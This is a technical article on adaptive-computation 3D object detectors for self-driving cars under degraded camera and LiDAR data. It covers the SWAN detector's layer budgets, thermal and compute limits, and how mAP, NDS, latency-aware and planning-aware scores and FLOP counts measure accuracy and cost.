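# Adaptive Computation for Driving Perception When Sensor Quality Varies

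## How a driving detector uses computation, and what poor sensor data does to it

Adaptive computation varies how much computation a neural network does from one input to the next. In a self-driving vehicle, each input is a frame, a set of camera images and laser measurements, and several frames arrive every second. The vehicle's software must find the nearby cars, cyclists and pedestrians in each frame, a task called perception. The central part of perception is 3D object detection, which places a box around each road user and gives the box a class, position, size and heading. Most detectors use the same amount of computation on every frame, but an adaptive detector uses more on some frames than on others and may also divide it unequally between the sensors.

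Perception shares the onboard computer's limited power and cooling with planning and control, and a detection that arrives late may be useless. But a detector that reduces computation on a frame that needs it may miss a pedestrian.

### One frame, from sensors to boxes

Cameras and LiDAR supply the detector's data, and each kind of input is called a modality. A camera records a dense grid of colour. LiDAR fires laser pulses, times their echoes and returns a point cloud, which is a set of measured 3D positions. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) introduced a dataset of a thousand 20-second driving scenes that many detector studies still use. The recording car had six cameras, each taking images of 1600 by 900 pixels 12 times a second, and a 32-beam LiDAR that turned 20 times a second and measured up to 1.4 million points a second. One image from each camera therefore gives about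 8.6 million pixels in total, while one turn of the LiDAR gives at most about 70,000 points.

Cameras and LiDAR complement each other. *MambaFusion* (Narayanan, Sai and colleagues, 2026) notes that cameras give dense visual cues but poor depth, while LiDAR gives precise 3D structure but sparse coverage. A distant cyclist may fill a good patch of an image but return only a handful of laser points.

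*SWAN* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) builds an adaptive detector on top of a fairly conventional network, which serves as the example here. The network processes images and LiDAR points in separate stacks of layers, called backbones. Each backbone turns the raw data of one modality into features, which are lists of numbers describing what lies in each small patch. The camera backbone is Swin-Tiny, a transformer with 12 layers. A transformer uses an operation called attention to update each patch's features with information from other patches. Swin restricts attention to small windows of the image and shifts the windows between layers so that information still spreads between them.

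LiDAR points need more preparation because they crowd together near the car and thin out with distance. SWAN uses the 8-layer LiDAR backbone from *FlatFormer* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which sorts the points into vertical columns 0.32 m square and discards the empty ones. Earlier designs ran attention over equal areas of ground. One area could hold 80 times as many points as another, so these designs lost time padding the nearly empty areas. FlatFormer instead forms groups of 69 columns each, whatever area they cover.

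The two backbones, followed by a few light layers that refine their output, can produce more than 30,000 tokens, each a feature vector for one patch of an image or of the LiDAR map. SWAN's base network combines these tokens following the design in *Cross Modal Transformer* (CMT; Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which adds to each token a code for its physical location. For a LiDAR token, this is a position on the ground plane. A pixel gives a direction but not a distance, so for an image patch, CMT samples points along the ray through the pixel, converts them to the LiDAR's coordinates and computes the code from all of them.

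Detection then starts from a set of queries, which are feature vectors tied to anchor points scattered through the space around the car. In each of six further layers, every query gathers information from the camera and LiDAR tokens together. Two small networks then turn each query into a class and a 3D box. The whole stage, from tokens to boxes, is called the detection head. *SparseVoxFormer* (2025) reports that the computation in this type of head is almost proportional to the number of tokens it receives, so a token showing empty sky takes about as much computation as one showing a pedestrian.

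### What poor data looks like

In the dark, a camera collects little light, so random noise hides faint detail in its images. LiDAR is unaffected because it supplies its own light.

Fog scatters the light travelling from an object to the camera and adds stray light of its own. *FogDrive* (2026), a synthetic dataset of driving in graded fog, uses a standard model from atmospheric optics:

I = J·t + A·(1 − t), with t = exp(−β·d)

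I is the brightness the camera records, J the brightness in clear air, A the brightness of the fog, d the distance and β a measure of the fog's density. Contrast falls exponentially with distance. By convention, a visibility of 50 m means that an object 50 m away keeps 5% of its contrast. In the same fog, an object at 25 m keeps about 22% and one at 10 m about 55%. Adding layers to the detector will not recover much of what lies beyond 50 m. Fog affects LiDAR differently. Droplets close to the sensor reflect pulses back and create false points, and dense fog sharply reduces the usable range.

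Motion blur occurs when vibration or a loose mounting moves a sensor while it is recording. This smears edges in the camera image and puts LiDAR points slightly out of place. *MultiCorrupt* (Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) imitates this with random jitter, one of ten simulated corruptions it applies to nuScenes. Wu and colleagues took their test conditions from this benchmark.

Beam loss affects only LiDAR. Emitters fail or weaken, or the vehicle turns some off to save power, and MultiCorrupt simulates the loss by leaving 16, 8 or 4 of the 32 beams. The nuScenes LiDAR covers 40 degrees vertically, so if its beams are evenly spread, neighbouring beams are less than half a metre apart at a distance of 20 m. With only every eighth beam left, the gap grows to over 3.5 m, so a standing adult can fit between two beams and return no points.

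Sensor faults vary in how long they last. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, sort faults by origin and observe that hardware faults are typically permanent or get steadily worse, while glare and other environmental effects are often temporary. A check at the start of a journey would therefore miss many changes in sensor quality, so a system that responds to sensor quality has to estimate it continually.

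A second type of sensor helps because darkness, lost beams and most hardware faults affect only one type. Yan and colleagues tested the extreme case by removing one type entirely from their detector, CMT. Its mAP, a score out of 100 here for how completely a detector finds objects and how few false detections it makes, was 70.3 with both sensors, 61.7 with LiDAR alone and 38.3 with cameras alone. These scores depend on a training method in which about half the samples contained data from only one type of sensor. Without this method, the same network scored zero when its LiDAR was removed, although all six cameras were working.

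A detector with both LiDAR and a camera must be able to work from either one alone. In *BEVFusion*, Liang, Xie and colleagues (2022) traced one cause of failure to designs that use LiDAR points to look up image features. When these designs lose the LiDAR, they cannot use the camera either. Beemelmanns and colleagues found that detectors that process the sensors in separate branches, or keep their tokens distinct as CMT does, withstood corruption better than one that mixes the two sensors' data early and treats both equally.

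Weather weakens the argument for redundancy. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) points out that severe weather can corrupt the camera and LiDAR at once, and MultiCorrupt's fog degrades both. Wu and colleagues applied fog only to the camera, reasoning that high-power LiDAR can handle it, so their fog results cover the easier case in which only one sensor is degraded.

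### The cost of treating every frame alike

The base network is static, so it runs all 20 layers, 12 for the cameras and 8 for LiDAR, on every frame. The camera backbone does as much computation on a noisy night image as on a sharp midday one.

Wu and colleagues' results suggest that some of that computation achieves little under simulated camera blur. The full network scored 67.65 on NDS, a composite detection score out of 100. SST, a LiDAR-only detector that does not use the blurred images, scored 66.43. The comparison is loose because SST is a different network, but the cameras do not seem to have contributed much. SWAN, limited to 4 of the 20 layers, scored 64.95, so the other 16 layers added less than three points. The gap in mAP was wider, at 5.4 points. Whether a loss of that size is acceptable depends on which objects are missed, and this cannot be determined from an average score.

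### What changes while the vehicle drives

Wu and colleagues divide the changes a deployed network encounters into changes in sensor quality, scene complexity and available compute. These are worth distinguishing because they call for different responses and can be hard to tell apart in the data.

Scene complexity depends on what is on the road. The average annotated nuScenes frame contains 20 vehicles and 7 pedestrians, but an empty street at dawn is much simpler than a junction at rush hour. Most adaptive networks assume that inputs differ in difficulty and that easy ones need only a fraction of the layers (Montello, Güldenring et al., 2025, *A Survey on Dynamic Neural Networks*).

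Poor sensor data can make a scene look easier than it is. Liu, Wang and Shi (2022), in *Understanding Time Variations of DNN Inference in Autonomous Driving*, timed several fixed networks on an embedded Nvidia computer and added simulated rain to the images. Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes candidate objects and then examines each one, took 320.7 ms on average in dry conditions and 309.1 ms in the heaviest rain. A lane detector dropped from 228.9 to 190.4 ms. Both ran faster because the rain hid objects and lane markings, so they proposed fewer candidates, even though the road was just as busy. An adaptive network that treats frames with few visible objects as easy could therefore reduce its computation when objects are present but hidden.

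The compute available to a detector can change for reasons unrelated to the road ahead, such as heat. *Thermal-Headroom Routing for Efficient Robot Perception in Extreme Heat* (2026) describes a test of a Jetson AGX Orin, an Nvidia computer for robots and vehicles, inside an outdoor enclosure at a 40 °C setpoint. A synthetic stress test drove the graphics processor to 95.6 °C and forced the machine to slow down, while an ordinary detection workload drew about half the power and stayed below the threshold. Heavy computation can therefore reduce the compute available. *ThermE* (2026) reports that the Orin's thermal protection acts only after most of the thermal headroom has gone, and then cuts clock speeds in stages. That experiment ran a language model, but the protection is built into the chip and would apply to a detector as well.

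A detector's running time also depends on the computer's power setting and on what other programs are running. RidgeRun's *NVIDIA Jetson Orin* guide lists a maximum graphics clock of 829 MHz in the 50 W mode and 421 MHz in the 15 W mode. When Liu, Wang and Shi ran the detector YOLOv3 by itself, the standard deviation of its running time was about 2% of the mean; with a second network competing for the processor, it rose to about 15%. On small robots, according to *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (2026), running high-resolution vision, LiDAR fusion and audio together can exceed what a compact chip can sustain, and the system then has to lower its frame rates or switch off a modality.

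### Ways of doing less, and what they guarantee

There are four common ways to vary the work.

- Switch detector: keep several networks and select one per frame, as EMC2, the system in *Towards Accurate and Efficient 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2025), does according to the traffic scene.
- Skip layers: a transformer layer adds a correction to its input, so a network trained for the purpose can leave a layer out and pass the input on unchanged.
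- Drop tokens: discard patches of sky or background before they reach the detection head.
- Stop early: attach small output stages partway through the network and finish as soon as one of them is confident enough.

Many studies apply these methods to images, but few apply them to fused sensor data. Of the 163 publications that Montello and colleagues reviewed, 16 concern sensor fusion.

Methods that save work on easy frames usually lower the average computation but not the maximum. Suppose a 20-layer network runs 8 layers on easy frames and all 20 on hard ones, and half the frames are hard. The average is 14 layers, a saving of 30%. Now suppose the computer has overheated and can finish only 12 layers in time. The network is late on every hard frame, and hard frames tend to come together, for example at a busy junction. A cap of 12 layers would keep every frame within the time limit but lose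 some accuracy on the hard ones. Wu and colleagues' main objection to existing adaptive networks is that they offer no guarantee for the worst case. SWAN first sets a cap, then reduces computation below it where it can.

Lowering average computation reduces energy use and heat, but a scheduler that must guarantee safety has to reserve time for the worst case. Liu, Wang and Shi give the example of LaneNet, a lane detector that finished in under 160 ms on more than 95% of runs but took 340 ms at worst. A deadline set by the worst run leaves about 180 ms unused most of the time. Capping the number of layers limits running time only roughly, because a LiDAR layer in SWAN takes about three times as long as a camera layer.

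When sensor quality falls, a system can compute less, compute more, or move computation from one sensor to the other. Computing less makes sense if the information is gone, as it is for a distant car in dense fog. If the information is faint but still there, more layers may recover it, and cutting back would be a mistake. Moving computation is an option only when a cap keeps the network from running every layer, because a network already running all 20 has no idle LiDAR layers to use when the cameras fail. A damaged sensor can also still be the more useful one. When Wu and colleagues blurred the LiDAR and left the cameras clean, SWAN under a tight cap still gave most of its layers to the LiDAR, and splitting the layers equally between the two sensors made detection markedly worse.

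## Scoring detections: mAP, NDS and scores that count delay

Limiting SWAN to 4 layers on blurred camera images lowered its mAP by twice as many points as its NDS. Both scores are calculated from the same detections, but NDS also includes how accurately the detector places and describes the objects it finds. Neither score depends on how long the detector takes, so they can't be used alone to decide whether a faster, less accurate network is better for driving.

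### Precision, recall and average precision

For each frame, a detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence between 0 and 1. The vehicle's software acts only on boxes above some confidence threshold. Precision is the share of those boxes that match a real object, and recall is the share of real objects that have such a box. Lowering the threshold keeps more of the fainter objects, which raises recall, but also more false boxes, which usually lowers precision. A missed pedestrian lowers recall, so the review *Real-time Object Detection and Associated Hardware Accelerators Targeting Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) gives recall priority in driving.

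Average precision (AP) combines precision and recall across all confidence thresholds. The scoring program sorts the detections of one class by confidence, then recalculates precision and recall after each box. Suppose a detector returns five boxes for four pedestrians, and the first, second and fourth boxes are correct. After two boxes, precision is 1 and recall is 0.5. The third box is false, so precision drops to 0.67. The fourth brings both precision and recall to 0.75, and recall stays there because no box matches the last pedestrian. AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall, here 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.69. The last quarter of the recall axis adds nothing, so a detector cannot get a high AP by finding only a few easy objects.

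Scoring detections requires a rule for when a predicted box is correct. Many benchmarks use overlap, the area or volume shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total they cover together. Under this rule, small position errors matter more for small objects. A pedestrian's box is well under a metre across, so a prediction one pace to the side has no overlap and scores the same as no prediction. When Caesar and colleagues applied overlap matching to published detectors, AP was zero for pedestrians and bicycles, so the detectors could not be ranked on those classes.

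The nuScenes benchmark therefore matches by distance. A box is correct if its centre lies close enough, on the ground plane, to the centre of a real object of the same class. The benchmark computes AP with "close enough" set to 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m, for each of ten classes, and averages the 40 results:

mAP = (1/40) · Σ (over classes) Σ (over distances) AP

It leaves out the parts of each curve where precision or recall is below 10%, because they are noisy. A class that never gets above both limits scores zero.

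AP varies considerably across the four distances. Caesar and colleagues report that PointPillars, a fast LiDAR-only detector, has an AP for cars of 53.0 at 0.5 m and 76.9 at 4 m. Traffic lanes are typically 3 to 4 m wide, so at the 4 m threshold a car that the detector puts in the wrong lane can still count as found.

Scoring also excludes objects beyond a certain range. The limits in d3d, an open-source library for 3D detection, are 50 m for cars and other large vehicles, 40 m for pedestrians and cycles, and 30 m for cones and barriers. A car braking at 6 m/s² from 100 km/h needs about 64 m to stop, so nuScenes scores are much less informative about motorway driving than about city driving. Most published scores come from the validation set, which, according to *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026), has 150 scenes, 6,019 labelled frames and roughly 122,000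 objects in range.

### What NDS adds, and what it can conceal

NDS includes five errors, which the benchmark measures only on boxes that lie within 2 m of a real object:

- Position: the distance between the two centres on the ground, in metres.
- Size: one minus the overlap of the two boxes after aligning their centres and headings.
- Heading: the angle between the two headings, in radians.
- Velocity: the difference between the two velocities, in metres per second.
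- Attribute: one minus the share of correct labels for states such as sitting or standing.

The benchmark averages each error over the classes and combines them with mAP:

NDS = (5 × mAP + Σ (1 − min(1, error))) / 10

Half of the score is therefore mAP, and each of the five errors can contribute at most a tenth. The formula reproduces the figures in the original nuScenes paper. PointPillars had an mAP of 0.305 and errors of 0.52, 0.29, 0.50, 0.32 and 0.37, which gives (1.525 + 3.00) / 10, or 45.3 points. MonoDIS, a camera-only detector, had almost the same mAP (0.304) but an NDS of 38.4 points. Its average velocity error was 1.55 m/s, and a detector gets no velocity points for any error above 1 m/s, so an error of 5 m/s would have given the same score.

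Tanaka, Minoda and colleagues at TIER IV, a self-driving software company, compared six detectors on the nuScenes validation set in *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025). The table gives their results on an RTX 3090, a desktop graphics card. L-mAP and P-mAP are scores they introduced, which the next two subsections explain. Their BEVFusion is a different network from the one Liang and colleagues published under the same name. L-HPO is a version of the LiDAR detector CenterPoint that they tuned for speed and accuracy together.

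| Detector | Sensors | Latency | NDS | mAP | L-mAP | P-mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | LiDAR | 34 ms | 52.6 | 39.0 | 38.0 | 8.4 |
| CenterPoint | LiDAR | 80 ms | 64.8 | 56.3 | 46.7 | 36.9 |
| TransFusion-L | LiDAR | 80 ms | 69.1 | 64.3 | 53.6 | 27.0 |
| BEVFusion | Camera and LiDAR | 119 ms | 71.2 | 68.4 | 49.2 | 26.0 |
| BEVFormer | Camera | 416 ms | 51.8 | 41.7 | 18.3 | 18.4 |
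| L-HPO | LiDAR | 45 ms | 64.8 | 57.7 | 55.1 | 36.6 |

PointPillars gets 19.5 of its 52.6 NDS points from mAP and the other 33.1, about 63%, from box quality. BEVFusion gets 34.2 points from mAP and 37.0 from box quality. The two detectors are 29.4 points apart on mAP but only 18.6 apart on NDS, because PointPillars' box quality for the objects it finds is nearly as high as BEVFusion's. An object that the detector misses has no position or velocity error, so it does not affect the box-quality half of the score. If PointPillars' mAP halved and its box quality stayed the same, its NDS would fall by less than a fifth.

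nuScenes has a partial safeguard. If a class never reaches 10% recall, all its errors count as 1. Above that level, missed objects cost only mAP.

SWAN's result on blurred images shows the same effect. The smaller network scored 5.4 points lower than the full one in mAP and 2.7 points lower in NDS. The NDS drop is exactly half the mAP drop, so the five quality terms added up to the same total for both networks. The smaller network described the objects it detected as well as the full one overall, but it missed more objects or reported more false ones, a loss that looks half as large in NDS as in mAP.

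Argoverse 2, another driving dataset, uses a composite score that instead multiplies mAP by the quality terms for position, size and heading (*Argoverse 2*, 2023). Halving mAP therefore halves the score, however good the remaining boxes are.

There is still some evidence that NDS predicts driving performance better than mAP. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, trained eight LiDAR detectors, saved each one halfway through training and at the end, and drove with all 16 versions in the CARLA simulator. The correlation with CARLA's driving score, which combines route completion with penalties for collisions and traffic violations, was 0.85 for NDS and 0.80 for overlap-based AP. With 16 data points, a gap that small could easily be chance. Removing all the quality terms from NDS still left a correlation of 0.82, so part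 of the advantage seems to come from matching by centre distance. Such scores are practical because computing one took about four minutes, while driving the test routes with a single detector took three days.

### L-AP: scoring a detection when it arrives

If one detector scores 60 mAP in 100 ms and another 61 mAP in 500 ms, mAP favours the second, although by the time its boxes arrive the traffic has moved. Tanaka and colleagues proposed latency-aware average precision (L-AP) to put accuracy and delay on one scale. L-AP compares positions at the moment the detector finishes. With Δt for the latency and δt for the half second between nuScenes labels, the calculation is:

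v_true = (x_true(t) − x_true(t − δt)) / δt

x_true(t + Δt) = x_true(t) + v_true · Δt

x_pred(t + Δt) = x_pred(t) + v_pred · Δt − v_ego · Δt

The first line estimates an object's real velocity from two successive labels. The second moves the real object forward by that velocity times the latency. The third does the same for the predicted box, using the detector's own velocity estimate, and subtracts the distance the vehicle itself has travelled. Matching then works as in AP, and L-mAP is the average over classes and distances.

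The vehicle's speed, v_ego, appears in the third equation but not in the second. Taken literally, this misplaces even a perfect detection of a parked car by the distance the vehicle drives during the delay. At 16 km/h, the average speed of the nuScenes recordings, that is 0.53 m in 119 ms, which is enough to fail the strictest match. The equations would be consistent if the true positions were relative to the moving vehicle, because v_true would then already include the vehicle's motion. But then a detector with good velocity estimates would lose almost nothing to delay, since an error of 0.3 m/s amounts to 4 cm in 119 ms. The losses in the table are far larger, so L-mAP appears to measure mainly the effect of uncorrected motion. A vehicle can measure its own speed and correct for it, and would then lose less than L-mAP suggests.

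The losses grow quickly with latency. PointPillars loses 1.0 point at 34 ms and L-HPO loses 2.6 at 45 ms, while BEVFusion falls from an mAP of 68.4 to an L-mAP of 49.2 at 119 ms. BEVFusion has the best mAP and NDS of the six detectors but the third-best L-mAP. It adds a camera to LiDAR, and it scores 4.1 points higher than TransFusion-L on mAP but 4.4 points lower on L-mAP.

BEVFusion scored low because it ran uncompiled. When Tanaka and colleagues compiled it for the same card with TensorRT, an Nvidia tool, its latency fell to 20 ms and its L-mAP rose to 68.0, the highest of all. On the weaker RTX 4060 Ti, uncompiled, BEVFusion took 277 ms and scored 31.2, well behind L-HPO at 41.0. With compilation, it took 47 ms and scored 64.8, while L-HPO scored 57.1. Which network is better therefore depends on the speed of the computer, and a vehicle's computer can slow down mid-journey when it overheats.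 The best amount of computation then changes too, although each network's mAP stays the same.

A second experiment concerned the input. LiDAR detectors often merge several successive scans into one denser point cloud, which also helps them to estimate velocity. In Caesar and colleagues' tests, going from one scan to ten cut PointPillars' velocity error from 1.21 to 0.30 m/s. Tanaka and colleagues varied the number of merged frames in CenterPoint:

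| Merged frames | Latency | mAP | L-mAP | P-mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 ms | 46.7 | 45.5 | 28.5 |
| 3 | 44 ms | 52.5 | 50.3 | 35.9 |
| 6 | 67 ms | 55.4 | 48.3 | 35.9 |
| 9 | 99 ms | 56.3 | 43.7 | 36.9 |

mAP rises all the way to nine frames, but L-mAP peaks at three. The latency at nine frames includes 19 ms for merging the points. Without those 19 ms, as in the comparison of six detectors, the same network scored 46.7 on L-mAP instead of 43.7, so a latency figure that leaves out preprocessing flatters the detector.

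Tanaka and colleagues also used L-mAP to compare spending on hardware with spending on engineering. They assumed that a computer costs $4,000 with the faster card and $1,000 with the slower one, and that each engineering step (basic development, a better network, a compiled version) costs $20,000. For ten vehicles and at most $60,000, compiled CenterPoint on the slower card scored 55.0, uncompiled CenterPoint on the faster card 46.7, and uncompiled TransFusion-L on the slower card 35.9. For a hundred vehicles, compiled TransFusion-L on the slower card scored 63.0 and cost $160,000, while uncompiled CenterPoint on the faster card cost $420,000. The prices are rough guesses, but in this example a better network was worth the money only when it also ran fast enough.

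L-AP becomes unreliable at long delays because nuScenes has labels only twice a second. Tanaka and colleagues estimate that, in normal driving, the true position they calculate is off by about 5 cm after 200 ms and about 20 cm after 500 ms. In an emergency manoeuvre, they estimate an error of more than half a metre after 500 ms, which is larger than the strictest matching distance. BEVFormer's 18.3 at 416 ms is therefore the least certain figure in the column. Other methods of scoring detections under delay are known as streaming evaluation. One of them, in *Benchmarking Perception to Streaming Inputs in Vision‐Centric Autonomous Driving* (2023), uses the velocity error measured without delay when calculating NDS, because the objects that still match after a delay tend to be slow or stationary.

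### P-AP: errors that place an object too far away

If a detector places a car half a metre too close, the vehicle stops a little early. If it places the car half a metre too far away, the vehicle may stop too late. Standard mAP treats the two errors alike. Tanaka and colleagues' planning-aware average precision (P-AP) changes the matching rule in three ways:

- It leaves out objects hidden behind others, on the grounds that they seldom affect the planned path.
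- It compares the distance to the nearest surface of each box. If the predicted surface is more than 0.5 m farther away than the real one, the box does not match.
- Boxes that pass this test match by the average distance between corresponding corners, at 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 m.

Under this rule, a prediction 0.75 m too far away scores zero. One that is 0.75 m too close fails only the 0.5 m setting, so it scores 0.75. Using corners makes heading errors matter in proportion to an object's length. A 30-degree heading error moves the corners of a 12 m bus by about 3 m and those of a bicycle by about half a metre.

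P-mAP reorders the detectors again. CenterPoint leads with 36.9, TransFusion-L and BEVFusion drop to 27.0 and 26.0, and PointPillars scores 8.4.

*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same asymmetry. Its score measures whether a predicted box fully covers the real object as seen from the vehicle, and whether the box's nearest corners are no farther away than the object's. The average of this score and NDS had a correlation of 0.925 with the collision rate in simulated driving, compared with 0.806 for NDS alone and 0.699 for mAP. Adding a related measure to the training of SparseDrive, a network that plans a path from camera images, cut its collision rate by nearly 30%. This is better evidence for the asymmetry than a correlation because it shows that changing the detector improved the driving.

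### The planning test

To see whether their scores track driving performance, Tanaka and colleagues used nuPlan, a benchmark in which a planner drives a simulated car through recorded traffic situations. *CaRL* (2025) describes nuPlan's closed-loop score as a sum of progress along the route, time to collision, keeping to the speed limit and comfort, weighted 5:5:4:2, which penalty factors then reduce. According to *CarPLAN* (2026), other road users either replay their recorded paths or follow a simple driver model that reacts to the car.

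In this test, Tanaka and colleagues gave the planner, PDM-Hybrid, the true positions of all objects instead of running a detector, and added one kind of error at a time.

| Error added to perfect detections | mAP | L-mAP or P-mAP | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 0.9277 |
| Delay of 100 ms | 100 | 94.3 (L) | 0.9267 |
| Delay of 200 ms | 100 | 88.5 (L) | 0.9143 |
| Delay of 500 ms | 100 | 78.2 (L) | 0.8978 |
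| Headings off by 7.5° | 100 | 91.1 (P) | 0.8539 |
| Objects within 20 m placed 0.6 m too close | 83.2 | 76.6 (P) | 0.9354 |
| Objects within 20 m placed 0.6 m too far | 83.3 | 24.7 (P) | 0.8578 |
| Objects beyond 20 m placed 0.6 m too far | 77.3 | 25.0 (P) | 0.9248 |

A delay of 100 ms lowered the driving score by 0.001, while placing nearby objects 0.6 m too far away lowered it by 0.07. Placing them too close raised it above the score for perfect detections, presumably because the planner then kept more room. mAP was nearly the same for both placement errors. A heading error of 7.5 degrees lowered the driving score more than half a second of delay did.

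P-mAP treats the direction of the error correctly, but it does not separate near objects from far ones. It fell to about 25 in both cases, while the driving score dropped only when the objects were near. The size of the fall also depends on the 0.6 m shift, which is just over the 0.5 m margin. Under the rule as Tanaka and colleagues state it, a shift of 0.4 m would not have lowered P-mAP.

These numbers suggest that accuracy matters more than speed for an adaptive detector. Skipping layers to save 50 ms is probably a net loss if it makes position estimates for nearby cars worse. If it only makes the detector miss objects beyond 20 m, it may do little harm at city speeds. An error of 0.6 m is realistic. In the original nuScenes results, MonoDIS misplaced cars by 0.61 m on average and PointPillars by 0.28 m, although those errors were in all directions.

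But the test starts from perfect detections, which limits what it can show about delay. The planner never faced a missed pedestrian or a false obstacle. The errors were the same in every frame, whereas a real detector's boxes jitter, and delay and position error never occurred together. A perfect box can drift by almost half a metre before it fails the strictest match, but a box that is already 0.4 m off may fail after drifting much less. This probably helps to explain why a 100 ms delay lowered L-mAP by 5.7 points here, while BEVFusion lost 19.2 points at 119 ms. The driving score is also an average over many situations, and 100 ms hardly matters in most of them. At 50 km/h a car travels 1.4 m in that time, which could decide the outcome when a child runs into the road. The result supports the view that modest delays are tolerable in ordinary driving with one particular planner, but it doesn't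 provide a general way to convert milliseconds of delay into metres of position error.

Extra accuracy does not always help the vehicle either. Cong and Luong (2026), in *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, ran the same camera detector on nuScenes at input widths of 320 and 640 pixels and passed both sets of boxes to a simple braking controller. They scored the controller's choices with a loss that penalizes too little braking, unnecessary braking and changes of command. The larger input changed the loss on only 273 of 3,376 frames. Across several datasets and controllers, 34 to 62% of the changes made the decision worse. In one frame, the detector found a bus at the larger size that it had missed at the smaller one, but it placed the bus in the vehicle's path when the bus was to one side, and the controller braked hard. On 25 to 51% of the nuScenes frames where measures of both detection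 quality and decision quality changed, one improved while the other got worse.

These figures come from positions estimated from a single camera image, and LiDAR would have located the bus more accurately. Cong and Luong also left delay out of their test, so the larger input improved accuracy without delaying the results. Even so, using the larger input on every frame did not reliably reduce the braking loss across the 850 nuScenes scenes they tested. An ideal selection that used it on at most one frame in five reduced the loss by 31%. That selection needs to know the outcome in advance, so it is an upper limit for adaptive systems. Most of the selection methods that Cong and Luong trained lost their advantage once the computation needed to run them was included.

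### Which scores to report

A single mAP or NDS figure leaves out most of what matters for deciding whether an adaptive detector's compute savings are safe. The most urgent addition is AP for each class. PointPillars and MonoDIS had nearly the same mAP on the original nuScenes test set (30.5 and 30.4), but PointPillars scored 59.7 on pedestrians and 1.1 on bicycles, while MonoDIS scored 37.0 and 24.5. mAP gives all ten classes equal weight, so traffic cones count as much as pedestrians. If cutting layers lowered pedestrian AP by 20 points and changed nothing else, mAP would fall by 2 points and NDS by 1, which could be mistaken for noise. For pedestrians and cyclists, recall at the confidence threshold the vehicle will use is also worth reporting, because AP averages over thresholds it won't use.

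Scores by condition need more care because conditions differ in more than sensor quality. Caesar and colleagues found that at night mAP fell by 55% and 58% for two camera detectors, and by 36% for PointPillars, which uses only LiDAR. LiDAR does not need daylight, so much of the PointPillars drop must have another cause. They note that night scenes contain very few objects and are harder to label. The rain label is also imprecise because it covers any scene with drops on the windscreen, even if the rain has stopped. A fairer comparison runs the full and reduced networks on the same frames in each condition, then reports the difference in their scores and the number of objects in each class.

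Near and far objects need different accuracy. When Schreier and colleagues weighted AP by the inverse of each object's distance, its correlation with the number of collisions rose from 0.90 to 0.955. Its correlation with the overall driving score fell, because the weighting favours cautious cars that complete less of the route. Scoring each distance band separately avoids having to choose a weighting. A band up to 20 m would match the planning test. The range beyond 50 m needs another dataset, such as *Argoverse 2*, on which *Bridging Perspectives* (2025) reports results at both 50 and 150 m. Within each band, the average signed distance error would be positive if the reduced network tends to place boxes too far away, which is the dangerous direction.

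An evaluation should report L-mAP beside these figures at every layer budget, along with the latency and the computer, power mode and software used. Without those details, readers cannot compare it with L-mAP from other work. The same table should include plain mAP, so that readers can tell whether a low L-mAP comes from poor detections or late ones.

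## Measuring cost: operations, latency and energy

Latency depends on the computer and its software, so many studies also count the arithmetic operations a network needs, which they can calculate from its design without running it. The count predicts latency poorly across different kinds of networks and for an adaptive detector, whose mix of layers changes from frame to frame.

### Operations, time and energy

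A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers, and GFLOPs are billions of them, here per frame. Most of a neural network's arithmetic consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running total. Engineers call that pair a multiply-accumulate, or MAC, and it makes two FLOPs. For a convolution, a layer that slides a filter of K by K cells across a map of W by H cells, the count is

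FLOPs = 2 · K² · C_in · C_out · W · H

where C_in and C_out are the numbers of features per cell before and after the layer. A 3 by 3 filter on a 200 by 200 map, with 64 features in and out, needs 2.9 GFLOPs, or about 1.5 billion MACs. The two units are easy to mix up. Barba Roque and Cruz (2026), in *FLOPs vs Real Work*, repeated an earlier timing study and found the factor of 2 in its formula but not in its published code. Two counts for the same network can therefore differ by a factor of two.

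Latency is the time from receiving a frame to delivering its detections. Throughput is the number of frames the system finishes per second, which can exceed the inverse of latency when stages overlap. Suppose preparing the data takes 40 ms and the network takes 60 ms. If the computer prepares the next frame while the network works on the current one, it finishes a frame every 60 ms, although each frame still takes at least 100 ms. Overlap can also reduce latency by shortening the time frames wait for a busy processor. *IndoorBEV* (2026), a LiDAR system for indoor robots, reduced its median and highest latencies by separating the stages in this way, with the largest gains on dense frames.

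Energy per frame is average power multiplied by time. A computer that draws 50 W for 100 ms uses 5 joules. If a lower power mode cuts the draw to 30 W but increases the time to 150 ms, the computer uses 4.5 joules and the detections arrive 50 ms later. A fair comparison covers the whole interval between frames, because a computer that finishes early still draws power while it waits.

### Why the operation count does not give the time

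Wu and colleagues measured both quantities on an RTX 4090, a desktop graphics card. The latencies below are medians, averaged over the five kinds of corruption they tested. PETR is a camera-only detector. In the "even split" rows, each backbone gets half the layers. In the "controller" rows, SWAN's controller, a small network that runs before the backbones, divides the layers according to sensor quality.

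| Network | GFLOPs | Latency | GFLOPs per ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| PETR (camera) | 1,100.2 | 44.3 ms | 24.8 |
| SST (LiDAR) | 372.9 | 92.8 ms | 4.0 |
| SWAN's base network, all 20 layers | 651.0 | 124.8 ms | 5.2 |
| 16 layers, even split | 556.4 | 120.9 ms | 4.6 |
| 16 layers, controller | 597.6 | 121.6 ms | 4.9 |
| 4 layers, even split | 362.0 | 98.8 ms | 3.7 |
| 4 layers, controller | 358.9 | 103.7 ms | 3.5 |

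PETR does three times as much arithmetic as SST in half the time, partly because its work is easier to run in parallel. The RTX 4090 has 16,384 cores, which can all perform the same operation at once on an image's full, regular grid. LiDAR data is mostly empty space, so a LiDAR network has to find the occupied cells, group them, fetch their features from scattered places in memory and write the results back. Those steps take time but add almost nothing to the operation count.

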